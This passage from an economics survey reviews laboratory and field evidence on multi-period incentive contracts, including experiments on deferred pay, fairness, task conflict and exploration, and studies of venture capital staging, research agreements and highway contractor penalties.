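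But effort guaranteed success in this experiment, so every agent who failed had idled in the first period. Some of them might have idled again under any contract. The contracts without memory offer a partial check, since they give the agent the same reason to work after either result. Under these contracts, nine of 33 agents worked after a success and four of 23 after a failure, a much smaller difference. However, most of these contracts paid too little to motivate anyone. Under the one that paid enough, seven of ten agents worked after a success and none of three after a failure. Nieken and Schmitz do not report a cleaner test, which would compare agents who idled and succeeded with agents who idled and failed, since only chance separates the two groups.

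### Fairness and mistakes

Many principals said they considered half the return from two successes a fair offer. If the agent works twice, a payment of 70 leaves the principal with 70 and the agent with 30 after his costs, while a payment of 60 leaves them with 80 and 20.

To see how far fairness can explain the choices, Nieken and Schmitz use a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which a player loses α units of utility for every taler he is behind the other player and β for every taler he is ahead. An agent who minds being behind at all would idle at first under the contract that pays 60. He would do so under the contract that pays 70 only if α were above 0.4, and under the one that pays 80 only if α were above 4.

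No values of the fairness parameters α and β explain why 15 percent of principals offered 25 or 30 per success, or why agents sometimes worked for such pay. Nieken and Schmitz therefore also allow for mistakes. In their model, players choose each option with a probability that rises with its payoff, so a mistake is rarer the more it lowers the player's payoff. Each player also expects the other to make mistakes. By log likelihood, the usual measure of fit, mistakes alone cover 45 percent of the distance between random choice and the best possible fit, and mistakes and fairness together cover 68 percent.

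The estimate of α is close to zero, and that of β is 0.334. By these estimates, people did not mind earning less than the other player but disliked earning more. A principal with this β who was sure of the agent's effort would still prefer paying 60 to paying 70, but her gain from doing so would shrink from 10 taler to 3.3, so she would lose little by mistakenly paying 70. Ten taler were worth only about 1.40 euros, and participants played a single round, so they could not learn from experience.

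Nieken and Schmitz knew of only one other experiment on how to spread wages over time, by Huck, Seltzer and Wallace (2011). In that experiment, agents responded strongly to deferred pay, but only a minority of principals paid nothing in the first period.

### One salesperson or two

Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, tested the choice between one agent and two with 474 subjects. They used the model of the merchant who wants two products promoted at the same time. Each sale earned her 15 euros. Promoting a product cost an agent 2 euros and raised its chance of a sale from 0.4 to 0.9. In the treatments with conflict, promoting one product also lowered the other's chance by 0.3.

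Kusterer reports these results, with amounts in euros:

| | Both products promoted | Average pay | Predicted pay | Principal's average profit | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, conflict | 37% | 7.20 | 2.84 | 7.50 | 12.16 |
| Two agents, conflict | 75% | 8.60 | 4.17 | 7.20 | 13.83 |
| One agent, no conflict | 88% | 11.80 | 4.98 | 14.30 | 22.02 |
| Two agents, no conflict | 70% | 12.90 | 7.20 | 10.70 | 19.80 |

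As predicted, a single agent was reluctant to promote two conflicting products, and without a conflict the principal earned clearly more with one agent than with two. With a conflict, the principal was predicted to earn more with two agents but earned slightly less. The difference was not significant, and the predicted gap was small. Generous offers persuaded more single agents than expected to promote both products, and principals with two agents paid out more in total.

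Agents responded to incentives roughly as predicted, but principals followed simple rules of thumb, and their contracts looked little like the theoretical ones. With one agent and a conflict, the principal should pay only if the product she wants promoted sells and the other does not, because a sale of the other product suggests that the agent neglected his task. Only one of the 60 principals offered such a contract. Nearly all the others treated the two products alike, and all who did paid more for two sales than for one. Most also made sure that an agent who sold anything would not lose money, and kept at least half of the net surplus for themselves.

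Because the agent chose both efforts at once, the experiment does not test Schmitz's opposite advice for sequential tasks.

### Pay that tolerates early failure

The theory also predicts that a principal who wants the agent to experiment should not reward early success. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this with 379 subjects, most of whom ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe and a price for the business district. The best location was the school, but selling there required a very different recipe, so subjects who moved there usually earned less at first.

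Each subject received one of five contracts. The first paid a fixed wage, the second paid half of all profits, and the third paid half of the profits from the last ten periods only. The other two had the same terms as the third, but the game would end halfway if early profits fell below 800 francs. One of these also promised a "golden parachute" of 250 francs if the game ended early.

| Contract | Away from the business district, periods 1–10 | At the school in the last period |
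|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of later profits | 82% | 80% |
| Half of later profits, with termination | 47% | 45% |
| Half of later profits, with termination and compensation | 59% | 65% |

Subjects who shared only in later profits explored most and found the best location most often. They also produced the highest average profit, 111 francs per period, compared with 102 for subjects on a fixed wage and 96 for those who shared in all profits, although they were paid less than either group.

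In a model where effort affects only the current period, an agent with this contract would do nothing for the first ten periods. Ederer and Manso found that subjects with the contract spent more time on their early decisions than those on a fixed wage, even though neither group's pay depended on early profits. What the subjects with the contract learned early was useful later, when their pay did depend on profits. They might also have taken the contract as a hint that exploring was wise. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other subjects both profit-sharing contracts and had them roll a die to determine which one they got. Of those who got the share of later profits, 69 percent still ended at the school.

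There is strong evidence that the threat of termination discourages exploration, but the result depends on the target. Subjects could reach 800 francs by staying in the business district, so only those who tried something else risked termination. If they could have reached the target only by exploring, the threat might have encouraged exploration.

The evidence for compensation is weaker. The last column of the table leaves out subjects whose game ended early, 18 percent of those without compensation and 27 percent of those with it. The difference between the two groups is no longer significant when one compares where all subjects stood after ten periods. Compensation increased exploration during those ten periods, but the increase was barely significant.

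Huang and two colleagues (2025) registered *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, a study in China and the United States with at least 523 subjects. It was still under way in March 2026.

### Venture capital

Real contracts involve larger stakes and experienced parties, but researchers rarely see the effort, and the parties choose both their partners and their terms.

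Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, examined 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 companies. The contracts divided rights to cash, votes, board seats and liquidation proceeds separately, and often made them depend on later performance. The founder's share of the cash rose with the company's success, as one would expect if investors used intermediate outcomes to motivate founders.

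But the same terms fit other theories. Kaplan and Strömberg consider them most consistent with models of who should control a company when a contract cannot settle every decision in advance. They also find the terms consistent with screening. A founder who privately doubts the company will turn down a contract that pays only for good results, so an investor can use such terms to pick the right founders even if effort is not a concern.

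Staged finance comes closer to the termination contracts in the theory. In October 2025, the US National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) added a version of it to its model documents. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* describes these "tranched" rounds, in which the investor pays in instalments, typically as the company reaches agreed milestones. Kapen, in *Milestone Money NVCA Standardizes Tranched Financings*, sees the change as recognition of how common such deals have become.

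Investors would have reason to fund a company in stages even if they could fully observe the founder's effort, because early results show whether the company deserves more money. A better test of moral hazard is therefore whether staging is more frequent where effort is harder to monitor. Paul Gompers tested this on 794 companies in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995). He found that investors reviewed companies more often in industries with few tangible assets and heavy research spending. This fits moral hazard, but investors also have the most to learn from waiting in these industries.

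A term can also be common simply because lawyers copy it from the association's model documents. The parties to a contract may therefore use it without having worked out whether it suits their project.

A more recent study, *Venture Capital Contract Design and Innovation* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), bears on tolerance for early failure. It covers 741 contracts for first major funding rounds of American startups between 2002 and 2016. Some strongly protected the investor if the company did badly. For example, a "full ratchet" lowers the price of the investor's earlier shares to match any cheaper later sale, at the founder's expense. Startups with such terms produced fewer patents and citations. The difference was minimal in the first year, peaked in the second and faded by the third.

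Zhang and colleagues conclude that these terms deter innovation, as one would expect if founders avoid risky research when they lose more from failure. Selection could produce a similar pattern. Investors may insist on protection when they already doubt a company, and a company with poor prospects may patent less under any contract.

### Drug research and public works

A drug company that pays a biotechnology firm for research cannot easily tell whether the scientists are spending its money on other projects. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (2010), Josh Lerner and Ulrike Malmendier examined 584 such agreements. When the research was hard to specify in the contract, the parties were more likely to give the financing company the right to terminate the agreement, together with broad rights to the results.

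This fits the use of termination as a threat where effort is hard to verify. But research that is hard to specify is also uncertain, so the company might want the right to terminate anyway. Uncertainty alone would not explain why the company also gets broad rights to the work it abandons, though a cash-poor research firm might concede them because it lacks bargaining power. In Lerner and Malmendier's model, the financing company must also lose something by terminating, or it would cancel too readily. The cancellation fee solves this problem in Bozzoli and Pommey's model.

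Progress payments in public procurement are harder to connect to the theory. Many reimburse the contractor's costs as they arise rather than reward an intermediate outcome, and they may exist mainly because contractors need the cash. Real firms care when they are paid, unlike the risk-neutral agent in the models. Jean-Noël Barrot and Ramana Nanda, in *The Employment Effects of Faster Payment* (2020), studied a reform that made the United States government pay its small contractors sooner, and found that these firms then took on more workers. This effect did not require any change in the work or the price, so the use of progress payments is weak evidence that anyone is using them to motivate effort.

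There is better evidence that contractors adjust their effort partway through a project. In *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts, and Risk* (2014), Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari used daily records of planned work, hours worked and delays on highway projects in Minnesota, where contractors paid penalties for finishing late. After unexpected setbacks, contractors changed their work rate as one would expect given the penalties, much like the agent in the two-stage model.
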